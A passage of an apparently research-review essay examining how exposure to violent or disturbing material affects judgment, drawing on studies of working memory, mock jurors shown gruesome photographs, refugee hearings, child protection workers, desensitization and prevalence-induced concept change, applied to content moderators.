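Roy and colleagues also excluded men who regularly watched extremely violent videos and men who had been through major trauma. The exclusions make sense because the clips had to be stressful, but they removed the volunteers whose viewing habits most resembled a moderator's.

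### Changes in the brain and changes in performance

Several experiments with violent film measured brain activity, but a change in activity does not by itself show that thinking got worse. Qin and colleagues (2009), in *Acute psychological stress reduces working memory-related activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, scanned 27 women who did an n-back task with digits and watched either violent or neutral clips. The violent clips reduced activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that supports working memory. Activity also fell less in a network that usually becomes less active during demanding tasks.

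These changes fit the theory that stress diverts mental resources from the task, but they don't show that the women missed more digits. A brain area can be less active because someone is failing at a task or because she is doing it with less effort.

Gärtner and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. They recorded theta waves, a rhythm of four to eight cycles a second that strengthens over the front of the head during mental work. Theta began to strengthen about 0.7 seconds after a sum appeared when participants had watched neutral clips, but took about 2 seconds when they had watched violent ones. Theta was also weaker after the violent clips during an n-back task later in the same sessions, a result the group had reported in 2014.

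The men whose theta weakened most after the violent clips also tended to slow down most, but this link was not significant across all 31 men (r = −0.31, p = 0.088). It became significant (r = −0.47, p = 0.013) only when Gärtner and colleagues excluded four men whose theta had not risen during the sums. Excluding them may be reasonable, since theta that never rises can't be delayed. Still, a result that depends on excluding four men is weak evidence that the change in theta caused the slower answers.

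Violent film may also affect people in opposite ways. The group behind the 2009 experiment later scanned 41 men for *The effect of moderate acute psychological stress on working memory-related neural activity* (2012). The men did an easy and a harder n-back task between violent clips in one session and between neutral clips in another. The researchers also tested each man for a variant of the COMT gene, which affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine and noradrenaline.

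The 15 men in the analysis with two copies of the slower variant were less accurate than the other 24 after violent clips, but not significantly so after neutral ones. Violent clips also had a relatively negative effect on activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the first group and a relatively positive one in the second. If this is right, an average across all viewers could hide real effects on individuals. But 15 men are very few for a genetic comparison, and such findings often fail to replicate, so an employer would have no basis for choosing reviewers by their genes.

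The school-shooting video mentioned earlier apparently did not affect digit recall in the young adults who watched it, all of whom had a history of childhood adversity. *Exploring stress response's role in executive function impairments among adults* reports that the video also did not alter the electrical signals linked to prefrontal activity.

These findings come from a narrow range of footage. Gvozdanovic and colleagues, Gärtner and colleagues, Roy and colleagues, and the researchers who ran the genetic study all took their violent scenes from *Irréversible*, a feature film with actors. Much of what a moderator sees is real, so the laboratory effects could be smaller than the effects on moderators. But the instructions in several of the experiments also encouraged viewers to feel involved, whereas an experienced moderator may try to keep her distance, which could make the laboratory effects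 larger.

### After an upsetting picture

Many items in a moderator's queue are still images. *Personality Traits Modulate the Impact of Emotional Stimuli* (Sugi, Sakuraba and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images affect performance on the next task. Thirty men in their early twenties saw negative, neutral or positive pictures just before 40-second blocks of a demanding memory test. In each block, white squares appeared in different positions while a speaker played Japanese syllables. The men had to say whether the position, the syllable or both matched what they had seen or heard two steps earlier.

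Participants responded more slowly after the negative pictures, regardless of personality. Sugi and colleagues had expected this mainly in men who scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to unpleasant things.

The experiment does not show how long the slowing lasts, because the result is an average over blocks of 16 items. The men might have been slow for the whole 40 seconds or only for the first few items. If a moderator spends 10 to 30 seconds on each post, a five-second effect would usually end before she finished the next one, while a 40-second effect could reach several posts. Comparing response times item by item would help show how long the effect lasted. Researchers would also need to test more pictures, since Sugi and colleagues used only two negative ones and the slowing might be specific to those.

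Brain activity was again a poor guide to performance. In the 11 men with the more sensitive personality type, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active after negative pictures than after neutral ones, but other participants slowed down too. In the 2009 experiment with violent film, activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex fell. A manager could not use either change to predict who would make mistakes.

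### Distress and misleading information

After watching a video, a moderator may read a user's complaint that describes it wrongly, and she then has to keep what she saw separate from what she read. Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, using a film under three minutes long about a fatal car crash.

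The 243 participants watched the film online, rated their distress and listened to a recorded summary. The summary described 6 of 18 details correctly and 6 incorrectly, and left out the other 6. For example, one passenger in the film dies of a broken neck, but some participants heard that she hit her head on the dashboard. Everyone then answered open questions about the film, judged statements true or false, and said where they had come across each detail. A week later, 199 of them took the same tests again.

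The false details misled many people. Sharma and colleagues' estimates imply that a typical participant answered about 42% of the open questions correctly when the summary gave a false detail, 63% when it left the detail out and 74% when it gave the correct one.

The gap between true and false reminders was smaller among more distressed participants, mainly because they did worse on the details that the summary had described correctly. They therefore seem to have benefited less from accurate information. They were also somewhat better at tracing false details to the summary. A distressed moderator might therefore be a little harder to mislead with a false complaint, but might also get less help from a correct one.

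These differences were small. Each additional point of distress on a 0-to-12 scale reduced the odds advantage of true reminders over false ones by about 5%. In the true-or-false test, the overall relationship between distress and type of detail was not significant (p = 0.09).

The study also can't show that distress caused the differences, because everyone watched the same film. People who are easily upset may differ from others in attention or memory, and those who watched most closely may have become most upset. Testing whether distress was the cause would require a second group who watched an equally detailed film that wasn't distressing.

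Sharma and colleagues expected distress to make people easier to mislead after a week, but the relationship did not change significantly over time. An exploratory analysis found a hint of a reversal among participants who tried to avoid reminders of the film. They were less susceptible to false details in the true-or-false test on the first day and more susceptible a week later, but the overall test for a reversal was not significant (p = 0.07).

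### When the images come back

Intrusions could affect judgment long after the first stress has passed. Clark and Mackay divide an intrusion into five parts: a memory of the event, its involuntary return, negative emotion, a mental image and "attention hijacking", in which the image takes attention away from whatever the person is doing. A moderator who suddenly pictures a killing while reading a long threat would have less working memory left for the threat. She might lose track of who wrote which message, or have to start again.

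The evidence for this cost is mostly indirect. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Korten and colleagues that linked intrusions and avoidance to poorer working memory, but the link could run in either direction. Clark and Mackay list control of attention among the factors that may make people vulnerable to intrusions, so people with weaker control may both have more intrusions and do worse on memory tests.

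To measure directly how much intrusions impair judgment, researchers would have to record them as they happen. Volunteers could rate posts with known correct answers and press a button whenever the film came to mind, as people did in the brain-scanner experiment described earlier. Researchers could then compare answers given just after a press with those given at other times. However, asking people to watch for intrusions may itself distract them or bring the film to mind.

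By a rough estimate, the total harm to judgment after a single film would be small. If six intrusions were spread evenly over the waking hours of a week, about two would fall within 40 hours of work. A moderator with 100 intrusions in two weeks, near the top of the range allowed for in Gauthier and colleagues' survey, would have about 18 in a working week, or about one every two hours. Even if each intrusion spoiled her next two decisions, they would affect only a tiny share of the thousands she makes.

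But intrusions are probably unevenly spaced. They are more frequent soon after the film, and Clark and Mackay describe a theory in which reminders of a trauma easily trigger them. A moderator who has watched a stabbing may seldom think of it while deleting spam but often while judging another video with a knife in it. She could then make most of her extra mistakes on violent posts while her overall accuracy stayed high.

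## Judging the disturbing material itself: juries, asylum cases and child protection

A juror has to think about a photograph of a stab wound because it is part of the evidence, whereas someone checking sums after a violent film can try to forget the film. The juror's disgust may distract her, and it may also push her towards a particular verdict. A content moderator rating a violent video is in much the same position.

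### Gruesome photographs and mock jurors

In a typical experiment on this problem, volunteers read about a murder trial and vote on the defendant's guilt. Some of them also see photographs of the victim's injuries. In a 2018 meta-analysis of such experiments, Grady and colleagues found that people voted guilty slightly more often after seeing gruesome photographs than after seeing neutral ones. The effect was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs.

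The measured effect of gruesome photographs depends on the comparison group. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave 102 psychology students a trial summary with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. According to Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007), 41.2% of the students who saw gruesome photographs voted to convict, compared with 38.2% of those who saw neutral photographs and 8.8% of those who saw none. If the groups were equal in size, that is 14, 13 and 3 votes out of 34, a difference of one vote between gruesome and neutral photographs. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from having any photographs. The students who saw gruesome photographs also reported more anger at the defendant, but anger at gore can't explain why neutral photographs raised convictions almost as much.

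Gruesome wording changed neither the students' emotions nor their verdicts. In a 2004 experiment, 34.4% of mock jurors convicted after reading gruesome descriptions, compared with 13.9% of those who had not read them. But Wisconsin Law Journal points out that the researchers in that experiment had varied the underlying facts, so the two groups were judging somewhat different crimes.

Jessica Salerno's *Seeing red* (2017) is a better test of gore, because every participant read a description of the injuries and saw neutral photographs. In the first experiment, conducted online with 193 adults, some participants also saw gruesome photographs of the victim, in colour or in black and white. The colour photographs increased convictions by causing disgust, especially among people who were more aware of their bodily sensations. The black-and-white versions did not have this effect. A second experiment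 with 354 people gave the same results. ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017) reports that people who saw the colour photographs were 2.5 times as likely to convict as those who saw no gruesome ones.

An older experiment contradicts the finding about black-and-white photographs. In a literature review, True credits Douglas and colleagues (1997) with the first robust evidence that gruesome photographs increase guilty verdicts in criminal trials. Among their 120 mock jurors, those who saw photographs of a murder victim, whether in colour or in black and white, convicted about twice as often as those who saw no photographs of the victim. Part of the increase may therefore have come from having pictures at all, rather than from how gruesome they were.

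Other experiments found no effect on verdicts. Nemeth (2002), in *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, put some participants in an angry or sad mood and showed others mildly or highly gruesome photographs. Neither the moods nor the photographs changed verdicts, but people who saw the highly gruesome photographs were more likely to choose a death sentence. Bean (2020) varied when and for how long mock jurors saw a photograph of a murder victim. Longer viewing caused more disgust, and disgust was associated with harsher punishment, but the photographs did not change verdicts. Both studies are university theses. If experiments that find no effect on verdicts are less likely to reach journals, the published ones will exaggerate the effect.

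*Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, a systematic review, covers nine studies that tested whether emotion explains the effect of gruesome evidence on verdicts. Disgust, rather than fear or general mood, seemed to explain it. But experimenters can't directly assign disgust the way they randomly assign photographs, so some jurors might report more disgust because they are already convinced of the defendant's guilt.

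Disgust at something unrelated to the case seems to have very little effect on judgment. Across 50 studies that induced disgust before or during a moral judgment, for example with a smell or a taste, people judged only about 0.11 standard deviations more harshly. The difference disappeared after a correction for publication bias. If disgust does sway jurors, it is probably disgust at the crime itself.

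### Refugee hearings in Montreal

Jurors usually decide one case, but members of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides asylum claims, hear disturbing evidence regularly as part of their job. Around 2000, most members heard two claimants a day for three weeks, then had a week to write their decisions. Many of the claimants' stories included torture or rape. In *The Complexity of Determining Refugeehood*, Rousseau, Crépeau and colleagues (2002) studied 40 disputed cases using the written decisions, expert reports and, for some cases, recordings of the hearings. They concluded that board members often protected themselves from what they heard in ways that disadvantaged claimants.

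Sometimes members avoided the material openly. At the hearing of a young man from Chiapas, Mexico, the chairwoman repeatedly said that she did not want to hear about his torture and that his written statement was enough. The board then rejected his claim because it did not find him credible. A Congolese woman's claim rested on her rape by soldiers, but her hearing focused on what happened afterwards. The members rejected her claim over a contradiction about when she noticed her brother-in-law in the vehicle she escaped in. They did not consider a medical certificate in their deliberations.

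Other members trivialized the evidence. One responded to a claimant's cigarette burns by saying, "You know, I smoke". Rousseau and colleagues interpret the remark as making torture seem harmless by comparing it to an everyday habit.

Board members could also lose empathy and become hostile. One claimant from Central America said soldiers had beaten him and another man, who then lay unconscious or in shock. The claimant asked the soldiers to help the other man, but they told him to leave, and eventually he did. The other man was later found dead. A board member angrily asked the claimant how he could have turned to their torturers for help, and five minutes later asked how he could have left the man with them.

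Some experimental evidence suggests that distress can turn people against a victim. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) pooled research on whether people think less of someone who suffers through no fault of their own. The tendency to do so was stronger in studies with more emotional impact, such as those with real and vivid suffering. But emotional impact was confounded with year of publication, so other changes in research over time may explain part of the pattern.

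In the 40 refugee cases, Rousseau and colleagues found massive avoidance of traumatic content in 75%, lack of empathy in 75% and cynicism in 50%. These figures do not measure how often such things happen at the board, because the cases were not a representative sample. The board refused to take part, so lawyers referred 60% of the initial 84 cases, and health and community workers referred the other 40%. A case qualified only if the board had refused the claim, at least two of the parties seriously disagreed about the decision, and the person who referred it had noticed a major legal, psychological or cultural problem. The researchers excluded 44 cases that did not meet their criteria or for which they could not get consent.

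The figure of 75% is compatible with almost any rate of avoidance across all the board's claims. Suppose the board had decided 10,000 claims and badly mishandled 100. Lawyers would remember the worst hearings and refer some of those, and a study of 40 might find avoidance in 30. If the board had mishandled 5,000 claims, the lawyers might refer just as many, and the study could again find avoidance in 30 of 40.

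The sample also can't show whether avoidance makes a refusal more likely, because it contains no successful claims. Members may cut short accounts of torture just as often when they already believe the claimant. Rousseau and colleagues' coders saw denial as a problem in more than 90% of the files, which the researchers attribute partly to how the files were selected, since the board had disbelieved the claimant in every one. They left denial out of their conclusions because a rigorous definition of it was hard to apply.

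It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from exposure to trauma. The researchers had little information about the members' backgrounds and did not check how well the coders agreed. More than half of the cases combined legal, psychological and cultural problems. A member who says "I smoke" may be numb after years of such evidence, but he may also be prejudiced, badly trained or convinced that the claimant is lying. The cases still show how avoidance can ruin a decision, because a member who refuses to hear the central evidence has to decide on the details that remain.

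### Child protection workers and simulated families

Researchers can get closer to a rate by giving many professionals the same case. In *Stress Responses and Decision Making in Child Protection Workers*, Leblanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012) had 96 workers each conduct two 15-minute interviews with a trained actor playing a mother, who was confrontational in only one of them. Workers completed an anxiety questionnaire before the first interview and after each one. The researchers also measured cortisol in the workers' saliva before the interviews, and 20 and 30 minutes after each one began. After each interview, the workers assessed the risk to the child on two standard forms.

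Both kinds of interview caused a stress response, and the confrontational ones caused more anxiety. Ratings on some forms depended more on the worker's stress than ratings on others did.

The team's reports on earlier trauma are harder to reconcile. *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure on their assessment* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2010) reported that workers with more past exposure to trauma, more stress or more post-traumatic symptoms were less likely to judge a child to be at risk. But *Assessing Children's Risk of Abuse* (Regehr, Shlonsky and colleagues, 2009), a conference presentation, reported that post-traumatic symptoms were generally unrelated to perceptions of risk and that earlier trauma had limited impact.

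The two reports probably describe largely the same people. The conference abstract gives a sample of 94, but some of its percentages are only possible with a sample of 96, the number in the 2010 paper. For example, 13.5% of workers had encountered a child's death from maltreatment, which matches 13 workers out of 96 but no whole number out of 94. The later paper covers three risk forms and the abstract only two, so the choice of forms or of analysis may explain the conflict. Either way, the link between trauma and lower risk ratings is not well established.

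Unlike most research on emotion and judgment, the study in the conference abstract had a correct answer, because the researchers wrote both scenarios to represent moderate risk. In one scenario, 70% of workers gave the correct rating with an actuarial form, which is based on statistics about past cases, but only 40% did so with a form based on expert consensus. The choice of form therefore affected accuracy more clearly than the worker's trauma history did.

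The same group later found a similar pattern in assessments of suicide risk. In *Suicide Risk Assessments* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2015), 34 experienced social workers and 37 students interviewed two actors, one playing a young woman in crisis and the other a depressed middle-aged woman with a violent partner. Participants with more post-traumatic symptoms gave lower ratings in three of six comparisons, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.32. Correlations of that size correspond to about 6% to 10% of the variation in those ratings. Symptoms were not linked to decisions about whether either woman needed to go to hospital, and neither burnout nor general stress was linked to the ratings.

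The 2015 paper suggests that affected workers may have asked fewer questions about suicidal thoughts (avoidance), missed clues (lost sensitivity) or tolerated more risk (a shifted threshold). Correlations between two questionnaires can't show who avoided the questions, though recordings of the interviews could. A lower rating also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the study had no correct answer to compare it with. The participants disagreed widely, with 30% wanting to hospitalize the younger woman and 63% the older one.

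Gruesome photographs tend to make jurors harsher, while trauma symptoms in these studies were associated with lower assessments of danger. Both could be true, since an immediate reaction to one photograph may affect judgment differently from the after-effects of years of distressing work.

Professionals' ratings can also differ for reasons that have little to do with exposure. *Forensic child sexual abuse evaluations* (2011) reports that three attitudes partly explained how credible evaluators found allegations of abuse: their emphasis on catching real cases, their emphasis on avoiding false accusations, and their scepticism of children's reports. These attitudes explained between 6% and 24% of the variation, depending on the exercise. If traumatized workers rate risk lower, researchers would have to check that the difference does not come from attitudes the workers already held.

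### Whether emotion is a bias or information

*Experience Effects on Risk Assessments* reports that workers studied by Leblanc and colleagues rated the risk higher on one form when the mother was confrontational, although the case details were the same. This could be a bias, with workers feeling anxious because the mother was shouting at them and mistaking that anxiety for danger to the child. But the shouting could also be evidence, because a parent who loses her temper with an official might lose it with a child too, and the workers' anxiety may have been how they noticed that risk.

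Lawyers have a similar disagreement about photographs. Bandes and Salerno (2015) discuss gruesome photographs as copies of reality, as information, and as a means of persuasion and manipulation. Courts in the United States and Canada can exclude evidence if its emotional effect outweighs its relevance.

The case for calling the emotion a bias is strongest when the jury must decide who committed the crime. A photograph of a wound usually does not show who caused it. If juries hear the same evidence about the killer's identity, but those shown bloodier photographs convict more often, the extra convictions are hard to justify.

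There is also evidence that jurors' emotions depend on the victim's race as well as the severity of her injuries, so they are not a reliable measure of how badly she was hurt. *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs* reported an experiment in which photographs of a White or Latina victim's body evoked emotions that condemn the wrongdoer, which made White participants more likely to convict. The photographs did not have this effect when the victim was Black.

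The case for treating emotion as information is stronger when the question is how serious the crime was. "Multiple wounds to the neck" may mean little to someone who has never seen such wounds, and a photograph may convey the force of the attack and the victim's suffering. On this view, a juror who feels nothing has failed to understand the evidence. In the results of Nemeth and Bean, gruesome photographs or the disgust they caused were linked to punishment but not to verdicts. This fits the view but does not confirm it, because a difference between two groups does not show which group chose the right punishment.

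The same distinction applies to a moderator. She can't tell from her horror whether a video shows a real death or a staged one. Her horror is relevant when the rule depends on how graphic the video is, though it may still be too strong or too weak.

To test whether disturbing evidence biases judgment or informs it, a study has to vary the emotional force of the evidence while keeping its content the same. Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses*, came close to this using a civil case about a man who lost his leg when his car hit a guardrail. All the mock jurors read a description of the injury, and some also saw an image of the severed leg. The facts were the same for everyone, but the image may have conveyed details that the description did not.

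A third group could receive those details in a less upsetting form, such as a 3D printed skull. In *3D printed skulls in court*, an interview study with lawyers, several prosecutors thought a printed skull might be less confronting than a photograph because it has no blood or soft tissue, although some participants found the prints upsetting too. If jurors who saw the print judged the case like those who saw the photograph, the photograph probably influenced them through the information it contained. If only the photograph changed their verdicts, emotion would be the likelier cause. Researchers would also need to record how long jurors looked, since the prosecutors worried that jurors and judges look away from gruesome photographs.

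The study should also include both strong and weak cases. If a photograph raises convictions equally in both, it has shifted the jurors' threshold for convicting. If it makes them worse at telling a strong case from a weak one, they have lost sensitivity, which is much harder to defend as a response to information. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* describes some evidence of this from Salerno's second experiment, in which colour photographs made jurors less responsive to the strength of the defence evidence, even though the colour of a wound has no bearing on that strength.

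Asylum decisions are the hardest to test in this way, because researchers seldom know which claimants told the truth. *The wrong mistake*, on errors in refugee decisions, refers to the "radical uncertainty" of fact-finding in this area. Researchers could use actors with invented histories, as the child protection studies did, but board members would then know that nobody's safety depended on their decision.

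## Repeated exposure and changing standards of harm

The Montreal board member who responded to a claimant's cigarette burns with "I smoke" may have felt little because he had heard so many such stories. He may have felt as much as ever but come to require worse injuries before he took a claim seriously. Or he may have been comparing the burns with something worse he had heard that morning.

Desensitization is a weaker emotional response after repeated exposure. It can look just like a shift in the reviewer's threshold for harm, or like a contrast effect, in which an item seems mild because the ones before it were severe. All three can make a reviewer more lenient, but a remedy for one may not work for the others.

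Researchers can't tell from a reviewer's hit and false alarm rates alone whether her impressions of the content have weakened or her threshold for calling it harmful has risen. If her impression of every item weakened by half a standard deviation, both rates would fall by exactly as much as if her impressions stayed the same and her threshold rose by half a standard deviation. Researchers therefore also have to ask how upset she feels and how severe each item seems, and to vary what she sees beforehand.

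### One street fight on two mornings

Suppose a moderator rates each item's severity from 0 to 100 and removes anything she rates 50 or higher. She would normally give exactly 50 to a video of a street fight that leaves one man with a bleeding face. She sees the video on Monday after ten videos of killings, and again on Tuesday after ten mild insults.

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, predicts different ratings on the two days. As Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, explain, the theory treats a judgment as a mixture of two comparisons. One is the item's position between the lowest and highest values the person has observed, and the other is its rank among the items around it:

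judged severity = w × position in range + (1 − w) × rank

Say the fight is halfway between the mildest and the worst things she has seen in the job, so its position is 50 on both days. On Monday it is the mildest of the last eleven items, which gives it a rank of 0. On Tuesday it is the worst, with a rank of 100. If w is 0.75, she rates the fight 37.5 on Monday and leaves it up, but rates it 62.5 on Tuesday and removes it. The value of w is invented, but with any value between 0 and 1 she would rate the fight higher on Tuesday than on Monday.

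The other two processes would affect her differently:

| Process | After ten killings | After ten insults |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitization | The fight upsets her less, and she may rate it lower | She reacts and rates as usual |
| Threshold shift | She still rates it 50, but now removes only items rated 60 or higher | She still rates it 50, but may remove items rated 40 or higher |
| Contrast | She rates it lower | She rates it higher |

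To tell desensitization from contrast, an experimenter would need a third morning on which the fight follows ten unrelated items, such as spam. Contrast predicts a higher rating after the insults than after the spam, while desensitization predicts no difference. In a real experiment, the ten killings might instead leave the moderator on edge and make the fight look worse.

### Violent films over several days

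The best-known experiments on desensitization come from the 1980s. Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod (1984), in *The Effects of Multiple Exposures to Filmed Violence Against Women*, showed men five films depicting violence against women. The men came to react less negatively to the films and to see them as significantly less violent and less degrading to women.

The weaker reactions fit desensitization, but contrast could explain some of the change in the ratings, because a man who has just watched four violent films may rate the fifth by comparing it with them.

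In *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Violent and Sexually Degrading Depictions of Women* (1988), the same researchers, Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod, then tested whether the effect carried over to a victim who was not in any of the films. Men watched either two or five films of one kind: violent "slasher" films, non-violent pornography, or non-violent teenage sex comedies and dramas. Later, these men and a control group who had seen no films watched a re-enacted rape trial and judged the defendant and the alleged victim.

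Men who watched the slasher films became less anxious and depressed as the films went on. They were also less sympathetic to the woman in the trial and, only after longer exposure, less empathetic towards rape victims in general. The two kinds of non-violent film did not affect how men judged the trial, so sexual content, or simply watching several films, is unlikely to have been responsible.

This result is worrying for someone reviewing reports of violence, because the men's feelings about fiction seem to have affected how they saw a person in a different setting. But it does not show that they judged the case wrongly, since a juror can have little sympathy for a witness and still weigh her evidence correctly. The films may also have influenced the men through what they implied about women rather than by dulling their emotions, and a courtroom account of an assault may seem mild compared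 with a slasher film.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent films and games make people aggressive. Sceptics object that laboratory measures of aggression are very different from real violence, and that studies with null results are less likely to be published. This debate doesn't settle whether exposure changes a moderator's standards, because she can misjudge an injury without becoming aggressive. But some of the objections also apply to studies of changing standards. Volunteers who watch one slasher film after another and then judge a rape victim may guess what the experimenter expects. Those who can't bear the films may drop out, leaving the people who react least. Viewers who know that the blood is fake may learn to take films lightly while still reacting strongly to real footage, which is what moderators mostly see.

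### Seeing the same wrongdoing again

Moderators often see the same material many times because users repost viral videos. Newer research has tested the effects of this kind of repetition, using short descriptions of wrongdoing instead of films.

In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants on how people judge misconduct by businesses, the sharing of fake news and various everyday wrongs. Participants judged an act as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it. They also felt less negative about it, and the less negative they felt, the less harshly they judged.

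In those experiments, people rated the wrongdoing only minutes after first reading about it. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested whether the effect would persist in daily life. For 15 days they texted five news headlines a day to 607 people in the United States. The headlines all described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and some were sent repeatedly. The participants then rated eight of the repeated headlines and eight new ones, in random order.

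Participants rated the wrongdoing in familiar headlines slightly less unethical than the wrongdoing in new ones, with averages of 79.40 and 80.85 out of 100. The standardized effect (dz = 0.12) was about half the size found in similar laboratory experiments. Participants also found the familiar headlines slightly more believable and felt less angry about them, and the reduced anger seemed to explain much of the difference in ratings. They are unlikely to have produced this result by guessing the study's purpose. When asked what the study was about, only 3 of the 607 mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned desensitization or changing feelings.

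A drop of 1.4 points would rarely change a moderator's decision. If the posts in her queue were spread evenly along the scale and she removed everything above a fixed point, she would decide differently on roughly 1.4% of them. But the errors would all be in the same direction, so they would not cancel out across a team of moderators who had all seen the video too often.

Early repetitions have the largest effect. Pillai and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of the number of views lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so the second viewing lowers it as much as the ninth through sixteenth combined. Sixteen views would lower it by about 2.2 points. The experiment doesn't support extending the curve to a moderator's thousandth video of a beating, because it stopped at 16 views and repeated the same headlines rather than showing new events of the same kind.

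This design is good at ruling out contrast, because familiar and new headlines appeared in the same shuffled list and neither kind was systematically surrounded by milder ones. But it can't detect a general lowering of standards. If two weeks of headlines had made people more tolerant of all corporate wrongdoing, they would have rated the new headlines more leniently too, and the difference between new and familiar headlines would have stayed the same. The slasher film experiments come closer to testing that general change, because they compared viewers with people who had watched nothing.

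Other researchers have conceptually replicated an earlier version of this finding, in which people became more tolerant of fake news they had already seen (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025, *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*). Their study was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data, so publication did not depend on the result.

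Moderators also see several accounts of one event, such as different clips of the same shooting. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, studied a similar kind of repetition in five preregistered experiments with 3,939 people, who read about each wrongdoing from three sources. They proposed that hearing about a wrongdoing from many sources dulls people's feelings but also signals that it is notorious, which should make them judge it more harshly.

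In most of the experiments that reported an overall effect, the dulling effect was stronger. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes an experiment with 1,003 people in which the headlines came from different news outlets, and repetition lowered ratings by 1.87 points. In another, 807 people saw identical headlines that different social media users had apparently shared, and ratings fell by 3.09 points. Half of the second group had to imagine that their ratings would be public. The researchers expected this to weaken the effect, but it did not. This is a small reason to doubt that making moderators more accountable would keep their standards steady.

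When Brady and Effron told people that each familiar wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled their feelings but no longer made them more lenient. A reviewer can therefore become more numb without her judgments changing, if something else reminds her how serious the material is. So moderators who call themselves numb have not necessarily become lenient.

### Recovery after a break

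Pillai and colleagues cite research suggesting that desensitization to unpleasant material can last for days or longer, so a day off may not be enough to reverse it. They also cite evidence that a faded response can return with time, particularly when people encounter the same thing in a new setting.

In their own study, Pillai and colleagues had people rate familiar headlines at least a day after last receiving them, and in some cases four days after, so the effect can last at least a day. How fast it fades is unclear because the headlines last received earlier had also been repeated at longer intervals, so the researchers did not analyse them separately.

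Reviewers would probably recover from the three processes at different speeds. The contrast effect should weaken as soon as the mix of items changes, perhaps within an hour. Emotional responses may take days to return to normal. A threshold that a reviewer has learned from years of decisions may not change at all during a holiday, because she has no reason to reconsider it. An experiment could test this by having exposed and unexposed reviewers judge comparable sets of posts right after the exposure and again one, three and seven days later. Each set would need new posts, or the repetition effect would distort the results.

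### When harmful items become rare

Standards can also become stricter. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that people often widen a category when clear examples of it become scarce. In the simplest experiment, students saw 1,000 coloured dots one at a time and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became less common for some students, who began to call some purplish dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. Students who saw the same mix throughout did not change their judgments.

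Two of the seven experiments were closer to review work. In one, 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. For about half of the students, the share of faces from the threatening end of the scale fell from 50% to 6%, and these students started to see some fairly neutral faces as threats. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

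This is the opposite of what desensitization would do. A moderator whose queue becomes cleaner would start removing jokes and arguments she used to leave alone, and might report that the platform was as nasty as ever.

The effect also works in reverse. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. So if a manager moves a moderator from a general queue to one full of violent videos, contrast and desensitization should both make her more lenient, and a researcher can't identify the cause from her decisions there. Moving her back is more informative, because contrast should make her stricter again fairly quickly, while desensitization would keep her lenient for longer.

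Levari and colleagues warned some students that blue dots would definitely become rarer. They told others to be consistent, and paid some of those for following the instruction. The category of blue still widened in every group. The researchers tested these remedies only with dots, so a moderator with a written policy and worked examples might do better.

But feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked why the 2018 results contradicted a large body of research on search tasks, in which people become less willing to report a target as targets become rarer. In a simulated baggage-screening task, for example, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

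Lyu and colleagues had 51 people judge coloured dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. As blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, people called more of the dots blue without feedback, as in the 2018 experiments, and fewer with it. Their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either case, but their threshold for calling a dot blue shifted.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, a person may notice that she is saying "yes" less often and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, she learns that most of her mistakes are now false alarms and becomes more cautious. In a second experiment, 48 people judged rounded or bumpy shapes. Those who had just finished the version with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped, and seemed to keep the cautious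 threshold they had learned.

A moderator's feedback falls between these conditions, and it may be lopsided. Users can appeal when she removes their posts, but nobody may tell her about a threat she missed. As harmful posts become rarer, she could miss more of the few that remain if she hears mainly about wrongful removals, or remove too many harmless posts if she hears nothing. To find out which is happening, a manager would have to check samples of both the posts she removed and the posts she left up.

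Researchers disagree about how general the widening is. Albrecht and Spektor cite research in which it appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that cultural expectations play a part. They also describe a 2022 study by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because the extreme examples keep borderline items in the same relative position. If the same holds for moderators, an occasional very severe video might keep their standards steady, but it would also expose them to more of the content employers want to shield them from.

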